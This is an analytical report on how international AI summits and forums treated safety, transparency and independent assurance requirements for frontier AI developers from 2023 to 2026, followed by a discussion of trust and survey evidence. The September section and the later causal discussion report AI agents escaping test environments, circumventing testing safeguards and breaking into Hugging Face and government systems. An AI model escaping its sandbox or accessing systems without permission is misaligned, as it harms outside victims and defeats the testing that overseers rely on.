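# Trust, transparency and assurance requirements for AI developers on international summit agendas

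## The forums and how their agenda changed, 2023 to 2026

Since late 2023, governments have met repeatedly to discuss what the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems owe to the public and to other states. Much of this discussion takes place at a series of AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. The G7 (a group of seven rich democracies that meets with the European Union), the G20 (a wider group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia) and the United Nations have also taken up the subject. The wording varies between texts, but the requirements under discussion are agreed safety standards, disclosure (including of serious incidents) and checks by bodies independent of the company.

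A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable yet built. One model may write software, answer medical questions and help plan a chemical synthesis. Because nobody can list all its uses in advance and regulate them one by one, governments focus on the model itself and the company that trained it, known as the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are developers, but a bank that builds a customer-service tool on one of their models is not.

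An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers adjusted during training) anyone can download, run and alter. Several Chinese developers and France's Mistral release models this way. After release, the developer cannot recall the files, monitor how people use them or switch off copies running on other people's machines. Many of the duties that governments discuss assume that the developer keeps the model on its own servers, so most of them are hard to apply to open-weight models.

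The summit texts are political promises, not treaties. A treaty binds a state in international law once the state has consented to it, usually by ratifying it at home. Other governments and the press can compare a government's later conduct with a summit declaration it signed, but no court will enforce the declaration. A government's signature also does not bind the companies on its territory. If a prime minister signed a declaration in favour of testing frontier models before release, and a developer in the same country released one untested a month later, the developer would have broken no rule. To stop the release, the prime minister would have needed a statute or the developer's own signature, and the signature would have been only a voluntary promise. If the developer were based in a country that never signed, the signatories could act only through the rules of their own markets.

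Declarations are still useful to governments because they establish terms that lawmakers later use, set deadlines that are embarrassing to miss, and create bodies that continue after the meeting.

### Bletchley, Hiroshima and Seoul

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. Russia did not take part. The summit made the safety of frontier models a subject for heads of government, separate from older debates about privacy or bias. The signatories agreed that companies developing frontier models have a particularly strong responsibility for the safety of their systems. They named testing as one way to meet it, but did not specify any tests or set a deadline. The summit also had two more lasting results. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute,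 a government body that tests frontier models, and the United States soon founded its own. The participants also commissioned a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the G7 leaders issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, with the European Union, had agreed the texts through a process that Japan began at the Hiroshima summit in May. The code directly addresses developers and lists actions for them to take. It is voluntary, and China, which is not in the G7, took no part in writing it. The Hiroshima process has continued despite its low profile. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes how the G7 added a reporting framework,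 under which developers disclose their practices by answering a common set of questions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, runs the framework, and work on a second version had begun by early 2026.

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced several texts with different signatories, of which the most important for developers was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral, as well as Zhipu AI from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish, by the following summit in France, a safety framework stating which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of danger. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model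 if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement on safety, innovation and inclusion. China attended but did not sign it.

By mid-2024, then, the summits had gone from a general statement of responsibility to named companies with a dated promise.

### The retreat in Paris and New Delhi

France and India chaired the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The organisers called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks before, and his vice president, J.D. Vance, disparaged what he called "hand-wringing about safety" at the summit. Britain, by contrast, officially objected that the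 statement did not go far enough on security and governance. The summit moved the agenda from the dangers of frontier models to investment, access and public benefit. The deadline set in Seoul for developers to publish their frameworks fell in the same week, and several had met it. The governments in Paris noted the Seoul commitments only in passing and did not assess who had kept them.

The names of institutions changed too. Within days of the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network connecting such bodies, originally a network of AI safety institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Officials in both capitals had evidently decided that they no longer wanted "safety" in the names. But the new names are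 only limited evidence of a change in the work, since the British institute kept testing frontier models and, as Brookings notes, the American one still convenes the network.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 made diffusion, meaning the spread of AI to countries and people who do not yet have it, the main subject of the series. India admitted some 300,000 people, whereas Bletchley had been a closed meeting, and Brookings called the result more of a trade show than a policy conference. The United States signed the Delhi Declaration together with 91 countries and international organisations, among them China, the European Union and every member of the G7. No earlier text in the series had drawn so many signatures, and no major power conspicuously declined to sign. The signatories committed themselves to spreading the benefits of AI widely. The declaration still includes safety, but as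 a condition of adoption (AI should be secure, trustworthy and robust so that people will use it), and the frameworks it refers to are "voluntary" and "non-binding".

The United States signed the declaration in New Delhi after refusing to sign in Paris. Brookings saw the signature as a sign of possible openness to voluntary cooperation, even though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that the United States "totally reject[s] global governance of AI". A simpler and equally plausible explanation is that the declaration contained nothing an American official would have had to refuse. The autumn of 2026 tested both explanations, because governments circulated two texts that were just as voluntary but asked considerably more of developers, and the United States signed neither.

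The organisation of the series made such swings likely, because it has no charter or permanent secretariat. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) describe informal governance, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, with hosts announced through 2028. They propose splitting participation into two tracks and adding technical meetings, so that a larger public event does not crowd out work on frontier models. Under the present arrangement, nobody is responsible for following up one summit's promises at the next, which is roughly what happened to the Seoul commitments in Paris.

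### The summer of 2026

Three meetings between June and July 2026 brought the subject back into older diplomatic channels, outside the summit series.

France held the G7 presidency and hosted the leaders at Evian in June. When governments and companies met in Paris in November, their declaration listed the "G7 Evian AI meeting" among its foundations, alongside Hiroshima and Seoul. The G7 is usually limited by its membership, which includes the United States but not China.

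In July the United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. The idea came from the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024, and the General Assembly set up the Dialogue the following year together with a scientific panel on AI. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and does not make rules. It widened attendance, since any UN member may speak there, including the many that summit hosts had never asked to help with drafting.

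By the summer, China had publicly supported common rules for AI. At the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for closer coordination of development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, leading to an early global framework with broad consensus, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). That report covers a later meeting, where a Chinese vice-minister of commerce repeated the message. The vice-minister added that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for setting the relevant standards and regards open source as part of AI's nature.

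That later meeting was the G20 innovation ministerial, which the United States chaired in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. The ministers adopted a joint statement, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The Indian news agency IANS reported in *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) that the ministers had overcome political differences to endorse policies for faster innovation, investment and growth. The trade sessions dealt with intellectual property, standards and supply chains. American and Chinese officials could therefore still agree on a text about AI whose theme was growth.

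### Three weeks in September, and Paris again

Security incidents involving AI agents had meanwhile changed the mood of the discussions. In July, autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Around the same time, intrusions by AI agents into government systems also came to light.

On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish president's office reported in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) that 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed at launch. Two of them are Finnish, and one, Ursula von der Leyen, signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier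 AI control call* that 21 countries and the Commission had signed. Other leaders can still sign the statement.

The launch signatories included Nordic and Baltic states, as expected given the sponsors, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Australia. Canada and Germany were the only G7 members among them; the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Hardly any frontier models come from the countries that signed at launch.

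These leaders went further than any summit had. They wanted mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. Their third demand was new for a group of heads of government. They asked UN members, though only to explore the idea, to consider an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Verification here means checking, by or on behalf of other states, that a commitment is being kept. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards or a halt are required. Neither idea had appeared in a leaders' text at Bletchley.

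Two days later, on 23 September, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on the risks of frontier AI, chaired by its foreign minister. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) identifies it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but at a briefing members only make statements. France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit for peace and security because it spreads expertise that could be used in cyber, chemical or biological attacks. Kratsios replied that governments may talk to each other about AI but that such talks must not "drift toward global governance", while the Chinese ambassador took the opposite position.

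According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate that same week. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. The centre also distinguished three scales of activity: coalitions of like-minded states, the universal UN processes, and a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The two governments had just contradicted each other on global governance in the Council, but they could still agree on something small and practical.

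President Emmanuel Macron then convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Published lists of its signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society bodies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the same states and companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry put online on 10 November, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft,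 Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Japan's Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one.

The Canadian page explains most of these differences by noting that the statement remained open and officials were still updating the list. The Dutch version is the latest official list, so nine states and nine companies is the better count, though Sakana AI's status is uncertain. The wording also differs. The Canadian text lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the matters that need urgent results. The Dutch text and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also list verification.

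The missing signatories matter more than the number who signed. Stanciuc reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI had all signed in Seoul, but none of them is on the Paris list. Of the nine companies on the Dutch list, only OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly at the frontier. Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere train their own general-purpose models, whereas Synthesia makes AI video and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models.

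Heads of government and chief executives both signed the Paris Call, whereas at Seoul governments and companies had signed separate documents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although their own government would not. The developers promised to disclose capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to keep the means to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models. The French safety group CeSIA said the document lacks teeth. The criticism has some merit because the signatories set no common limit on risk, so two developers could both keep their promises while accepting very different dangers.

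In November, officials from ten countries, this time including the United States, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the other nine as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration barely addresses developers' duties to the public. Five of the other nine signatories had also signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call or the Paris Call, so for many governments the two agendas do not compete.

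### The Manchester Compact, Miami and Geneva

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. In September its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the country as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, according to a Politico report cited in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he outlined the plan to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior members of parliament who question the prime minister, calling it the "Manchester Compact" and proposing that it be the first item on the G20's agenda.

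The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" on which he wants agreement:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, because developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
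- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The middle two correspond closely to disclosure and independent assurance. The first is about control and would be the hardest to turn into a test, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee the result it describes. The last is more an aspiration than a requirement. Burnham did not say whether the compact would bind states, companies or both, or who would check compliance. No draft is public, and nobody has signed anything.

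The prime minister based his case on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He said the world was nearing a tipping point, cited conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and had the institute publish a letter on the growing risks that afternoon. He was also responding to a cyberattack that had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had help from AI tools. He offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to developers for independent evaluation, and promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami.

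The plan's main difficulty is that the G20 decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting from 4 December, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Its title refers to a "coalition of the willing", which suggests a fallback in which a narrower group signs without the rest. That would be easier to achieve, but it would closely resemble the Paris Call and lose the G20's one advantage, which is that it includes both Washington and Beijing.

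As of 5 December 2026, the G20's leaders have made no statement on AI under the American presidency because they do not meet until 14 and 15 December, at the Trump National Doral resort near Miami. Local experts interviewed for *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) thought AI might be a major topic, but there are two reasons to expect little on developers' duties. The innovation ministers' September statement, which Chinese officials described as preparation for the leaders' summit, suggests a focus on growth. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said Washington had hollowed out the G20 agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the American and Chinese presidents to meet. Any discussion of AI between the two presidents could matter more than the communiqué.

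The fifth AI summit will follow Miami, at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are using AI for prosperity and progress for all, and fostering trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as delegate to shape the programme. A series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" will involve governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Compared with New Delhi, the agenda again gives safe use equal weight with diffusion. The agenda does not yet include requirements on developers, and the organisers have deliberately left the framework open so that they can adapt it to events. The G20 leaders will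 then meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), so Britain will have five months after Geneva to finish a compact.

### Did the forums move towards safety and assurance?

The agenda did not move consistently towards safety and independent checking. The table compares the main texts to show the exceptions, with separate columns for the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

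| Text | Date | States | US signed | China signed | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Frontier safety |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Yes | No | Safety, innovation, inclusion |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement | Feb 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | Inclusion, sustainability |
| Delhi Declaration | Feb 2026 | About 90, with organisations | Yes | Yes | Diffusion |
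| G20 innovation ministers' statement | Sept 2026 | G20, by consensus | Yes | Yes | Innovation and growth |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Sept 2026 | 20 and the European Commission at launch | No | No | Testing, reporting, verification |
| Paris Call | Nov 2026 | 9, with 9 companies | No | No | Evaluation, incident sharing, shutdown |
| San Francisco Declaration | Nov 2026 | 10 | Yes | No | Protecting AI technology |

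Trust, transparency and assurance requirements lost ground on summit agendas in 2025 and regained it in 2026, but with different participants. The Bletchley Declaration is the only text in the table that is mainly about safety and signed by both the United States and China. The texts both countries have signed since then are about adoption or growth. The texts with the most demanding provisions for developers have the support of the fewest states, or at least lack the support of the governments with legal power over most frontier developers.

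The change of government in Washington accounts for part of the retreat. The Biden administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, the Trump administration refused in Paris three weeks after taking office, and American officials used much the same language in February and September 2026. But this does not explain what other governments did. Macron was already president of France when the 2025 summit gave safety a marginal place, and he convened the Paris Call 21 months later. Britain had a Labour government both when it refused to sign in 2025 and when it signed in 2026. The prime minister had changed in between, which may have helped, but Britain's stated complaint in 2025 was that the text did too little on security.

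Economic competition is also part of the explanation, though it explains who signed better than when they signed. France wanted investment from its 2025 summit, and India wanted to show itself as a place where AI gets built and used. Those incentives had not weakened by the autumn of 2026, and both the G20 ministers' statement and the San Francisco Declaration came out of them. If competition alone had caused the retreat, it should also have prevented the return. Competition does fit the membership of the two autumn texts, since most of the states that signed them are exposed to frontier models but earn little from building them, and a requirement to test before release costs countries such as Finland or Kenya very little.

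The incidents of mid-2026 most likely explain the timing. The leaders who signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call cited them as a reason, describing AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and getting into real-world systems without permission. Anthony Albanese of Australia signed on 21 September and two days later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions played a similar part in Burnham's announcement. But some of the work was already under way, since the G7 met at Evian before the Hugging Face intrusion and the UN had planned its Dialogue a year ahead. And the G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill only weeks after that intrusion and still produced principles for innovation.

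Chapel Hill suggests that alarm alone was not enough to put control on the agenda. At about the same time, largely the same governments wrote about growth when the United States chaired and about control when Finland, Norway or France did. The incidents gave willing hosts an opportunity to raise control, but the host still decided what the meeting was about. Safety work had also continued through 2025, when summits paid it less attention, in the Hiroshima reporting framework, Bengio's scientific report and the testing institutes. Officials in September 2026 could therefore build on existing work, and the Paris Call listed Hiroshima and Seoul among its starting points.

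## Trust as a reason for requirements

The New Delhi declaration and the theme of the Geneva summit both appeal to trust. Whether trust is a good reason to ask anything of developers depends on what "trust" means and on whether people use AI more when they trust it more.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something at the risk of being let down, and trustworthiness is whether the thing deserves that reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is an attitude, trustworthiness is a property, and either can exist without the other. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) points out that users' expertise and personality also affect how far they trust an AI system. A developer therefore cannot assume that improving its model will make users trust it more.

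People usually trust others to do particular things. A teacher may trust a chatbot to draft a letter to parents but not to mark an exam. The Next Web reported on a poll in which people could rate Chinese AI as the best and still not want to give it their data. A survey question about trusting "AI" doesn't name a task, so respondents have to supply one.

Most philosophers think trust involves more than reliance. If an alarm clock fails, its owner is disappointed but not betrayed. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies this distinction to medicine. It argues that an AI system has no goodwill towards a patient and no motive to act in her interest, so she can rely on it but cannot trust it as she might trust a doctor. On this view, trust in AI is trust in the people who build, sell and supervise it. Requirements on developers fit this view because a company, unlike a model, can make a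 promise and break it. The surveys below are mostly about AI systems, and they measure something closer to willingness to rely on them.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for two decades that institutions should stop trying to increase trust. Her *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* proposes that they aim instead for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". Her example is Bernard Madoff, who took billions of dollars from people who trusted him for almost two decades, and for whom more trust would only have meant more victims. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) lists three things to look for in an institution: honesty in its claims, competence at the relevant task, and reliability in both.

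O'Neill does not think disclosure is enough for making that judgement. Transparency only makes material public, and people with little time or knowledge often cannot find, understand or assess it. A school deciding whether to buy a model will learn almost nothing from 200 pages of the developer's test results, though a rival's engineers will learn a lot. According to the summary of O'Neill's 2002 lecture *Trust and Transparency*, openness also destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. A developer could mislead people by publishing accurate results for only the tests on which its model did well.

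O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from the same lecture series, observed that reports of mistrust grew as Britain imposed ever more audits and targets on its public services. This is weak evidence that audits cause mistrust, partly because O'Neill doubts that opinion polls measure trust. Her point about incentives is stronger. Officials choose indicators that are easy to measure, and institutions then work towards them. For example, a school has reason to choose an exam board that sets easier papers, even if its syllabus is worse.

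### Whose trust, and in whom

Summit texts use one word for at least four relationships.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash relies on the answer and on the company to look after what she typed, but she cannot check either. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 47 countries, found that 84% of people in emerging economies had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 64% in advanced economies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America that found distrust of both AI and the executives promoting it.

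A bank that builds on a developer's model can run its own tests, write terms into a contract and sue if the developer breaks them. *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, reports that executives at meetings held by an American think tank wanted assurances they could show to their boards, regulators and clients that AI is reliable, secure, confidential and safe.

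Governments depend on developers to warn them of dangers that nobody outside the companies has seen yet. Developers have to hand over commercial secrets and need confidence in what officials do with them. The same article criticises the White House for disclosing so little about its voluntary process for evaluating cyber risks from advanced AI that developers, Congress and allies struggle to judge how rigorous or fair the process is.

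Finally, a state with no frontier developers of its own has to rely on other states to supervise theirs. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Opinion varies a great deal by country. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that in Pew's next survey, of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, China was the most trusted regulator in several countries, including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. People may not trust their own governments either. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trusted theirs to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%,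 and the share in Singapore was 81%. All these figures measure public opinion, whereas a foreign ministry deciding whether to rely on another state would want evidence that the other state could not easily fake.

A requirement can improve one of these relationships without affecting the others. If a developer sends confidential test results for a model to Britain's AI Security Institute, British officials have a better reason to rely on the developer, but a nurse in Nairobi who uses the model does not.

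### The adoption argument

The full text of the New Delhi declaration, which Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, reproduces, describes secure, trustworthy and robust AI as "foundational to building trust and maximising societal and economic benefits". The signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. For Geneva, BAKOM calls the two priorities, prosperity and responsible use, "complementary". Neither text explains how trust leads to benefits. As an argument for requirements, the reasoning needs four premises:

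1. Distrust holds back the use of AI.
2. Requirements on developers make AI more trustworthy.
3. People notice and trust AI more.
4. Use then rises.

The argument appeals to diplomats because it gives a government that mainly wants growth a reason to support safety. Civil society groups sometimes start instead from the premise that adoption is already rapid. After the New Delhi summit, the non-profit Partnership on AI argued in *Building Momentum* that this rapid adoption needs standardised monitoring if it is to lead to shared prosperity. This reasoning does not depend on the claim that distrust is slowing adoption.

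The most detailed evidence on whether distrust holds back AI use comes from Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne. They surveyed 48,340 people online between November 2024 and January 2025, about 1,000 in each country, and in most countries matched the samples to the adult population by age, gender and region. KPMG, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, paid part of the cost, but the university team ran the research independently. Half the respondents had a university education, a far larger share than in the general population of countries such as India or Nigeria.

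In this survey, 66% of people used AI regularly and 54% were wary of trusting it, which means that many regular users must have been wary. Regular use included using AI once every few months. The researchers also asked the 27% of employees who never used AI at work why they didn't. The most common reason, chosen by 58%, was that AI tools were not helpful or required for their job. Only 12% said they did not trust the tools, or about 3% of all employees. Distrust was a more common reason in some rich countries, including the United States, Australia and Sweden, where 15% to 20% of non-users mentioned it.

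Trends over time are even harder to reconcile with the premise. In 17 countries that the team also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while trust fell in most of those countries. In Brazil, the share of people worried about AI rose from half to three-quarters.

More recent surveys show the same mixture. In the 32 countries covered by Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), almost as many people are nervous about AI as excited, and often the same people are both. The exact levels depend on the question. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries. Yet in Pew's 2025 data, people were more concerned than excited everywhere except Israel and South Korea, according to the Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*.

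Comparisons between countries give the premise more support. People in emerging economies trust AI more than people in advanced ones (57% against 39%) and more of them use it regularly (80% against 58%), and the gap remains after controlling for age and education. But trust may result from use, or people may both trust and use AI because they expect to benefit from it.

More than a billion people now use AI, so distrust does not stop most people from trying it, though it may limit what they use it for. O'Neill's test is whether people act on their distrust when they have a choice, as people who mistrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water. By that test, people who choose a free chatbot for their letters trust it for that task. A job applicant has no choice when an employer screens her application with AI, so her "use" is not evidence of whether she trusts it. The premise that distrust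 holds back adoption is most plausible for high-stakes purchases by hospitals and banks. The evidence there comes mostly from surveys of what executives say they want, and none of these surveys measured how many purchases distrust had prevented.

Opinion surveys cannot show whether requirements make AI more trustworthy. Requiring developers to test for a real danger and fix what the tests find would make a model safer, but requiring them to report a score might only encourage them to train for the score, much as schools pick the easier exam.

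Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of people were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Awareness was lowest in the Czech Republic, at 5%, although the European Union's AI Act had entered into force there a few months earlier. Opinions about whether safeguards are adequate also do not closely match the rules in place. In India, which had no statute devoted to AI, 73% thought existing safeguards were adequate, compared with 23% in Finland, where the AI Act applies.

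In the study, people who thought regulation adequate were also much more likely to trust AI, with a correlation of 0.67 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This result needs careful interpretation because, if most respondents know of no law, their answers on adequacy probably reflect a general feeling that somebody is in charge. Institutional factors also had the largest influence on trust in the study's statistical model. But these factors combined belief in the safeguards with confidence in companies and governments, and confidence in the companies that make AI is already close to trust in AI.

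Most people (83%) say they would be more willing to trust a system that had assurance mechanisms. The right to withhold their data was the most popular mechanism (86%), and checking by an independent third party was the least popular (74%). These are predictions about their own attitudes, and O'Neill's warning that it is easy to say things without acting on them applies to promises of trust as well as to complaints of distrust.

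Perceived adequacy of regulation correlates with AI use at 0.45, less strongly than with trust. Income could explain part of this correlation, since high earners were far more likely than low earners to think the rules sufficient (69% against 28%), and were also more likely to use AI and to have had training in it. A convincing test of whether requirements increase use would follow similar countries before and after one of them introduced a requirement, which a survey taken at one time cannot do. In the 17 countries surveyed twice, AI use at work rose by 13 percentage points, while perceived adequacy of the rules did not change overall.

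The adoption argument is therefore a weak general case for requirements. It may hold for buyers who can tell whether a developer has met a requirement and would otherwise refuse to buy.

### The argument from competition

Competition provides another argument for requirements, one that does not depend on public attitudes. A developer that is alone in spending time and money on safety may lose customers to its rivals. If so, even a company that wants to be careful will do less than it would like, and only a rule that binds all developers can change this.

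In an example with invented numbers, two developers each expect to earn $10 billion from a new model. Three more months of testing would cost a developer $1 billion. If only one waits to do the testing, the other takes $3 billion of its business. Each developer that skips the testing creates a risk of accidents that costs each company $1 billion in lost confidence. The table gives earnings in billions of dollars, with developer A's first.

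| | B tests longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | 9, 9 | 5, 12 |
| **A releases now** | 12, 5 | 8, 8 |

Whatever B does, A earns $3 billion more by releasing now than by testing first, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release now and earn $8 billion each, although each would have earned $9 billion if both had tested. A rule that makes both test leaves both better off and protects any outsiders whom an accident would have hurt.

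Suppose a third developer, outside the rule, takes $3 billion from each of them while they wait. A and B then earn at most $6 billion, less than they earned without any rule. The argument therefore works only for a requirement that covers every serious competitor, including foreign ones. It also works only if safety work delays or weakens the product, customers will not pay enough extra to make up for this, and somebody can catch a developer that cheats.

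Events in September 2026 fit the argument fairly well. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed on 12 September that the industry needed to slow down, or "pace", development. Companies in such a trap would be expected to want a joint limit that none of them will adopt alone. A less generous reading is that established companies can afford rules that would burden newer rivals. The White House replied that slowing down would help China. Businesses were meanwhile trying open-weight models, mostly Chinese, which a slowdown by American developers would not affect. The hardest condition to meet is therefore that a rule must reach every serious competitor.

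The main reply is that the market already rewards care. In the example, the incentive to rush disappears if testing brings a developer more than $3 billion in extra sales or lower insurance premiums. Some evidence supports this reply. Financial, health-care and life sciences firms are among the largest buyers of AI, and the executives who spoke to the council saw assurances as a competitive advantage for American AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, though no law requires it.

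But customers pay mainly to avoid harm to themselves. A bank will pay for a model that keeps its records confidential, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that was not a customer. An insurer covering the developer's liability would care about such victims, but it can reward careful developers only if it can identify them and estimate the likely losses. Both are difficult when models change every few months, and the worst accidents could cost more than any policy would pay. The market is therefore likely to reward reliability and confidentiality more than protection for outsiders, so the case for binding requirements is strongest where outsiders bear the risk.

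### Safe but distrusted, trusted but unsafe

People leave a system unused when they trust it too little and misuse it when they trust it too much. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats trust as warranted if it would change when the system's trustworthiness changed. If a model became worse and its users still trusted it just as much, their trust would have little to do with how trustworthy the model was.

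A hospital might buy a model for reading chest X-rays that misses fewer tumours in trials than its radiologists do, only for the radiologists to ignore it. A stricter safety standard would add cost without changing their minds, because the model is already safe. They need evidence they can assess, such as results for patients like theirs from a body with no stake in the sale. Clear rules on who is liable when a doctor follows a wrong suggestion would also help, as would the ability to overrule the model. If the radiologists are instead worried about what the developer does with patients' scans, limits on data use would be more relevant. If they fear for their jobs, no safety requirement will reassure them. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that this fear is common, based on Pew's 37-country survey.

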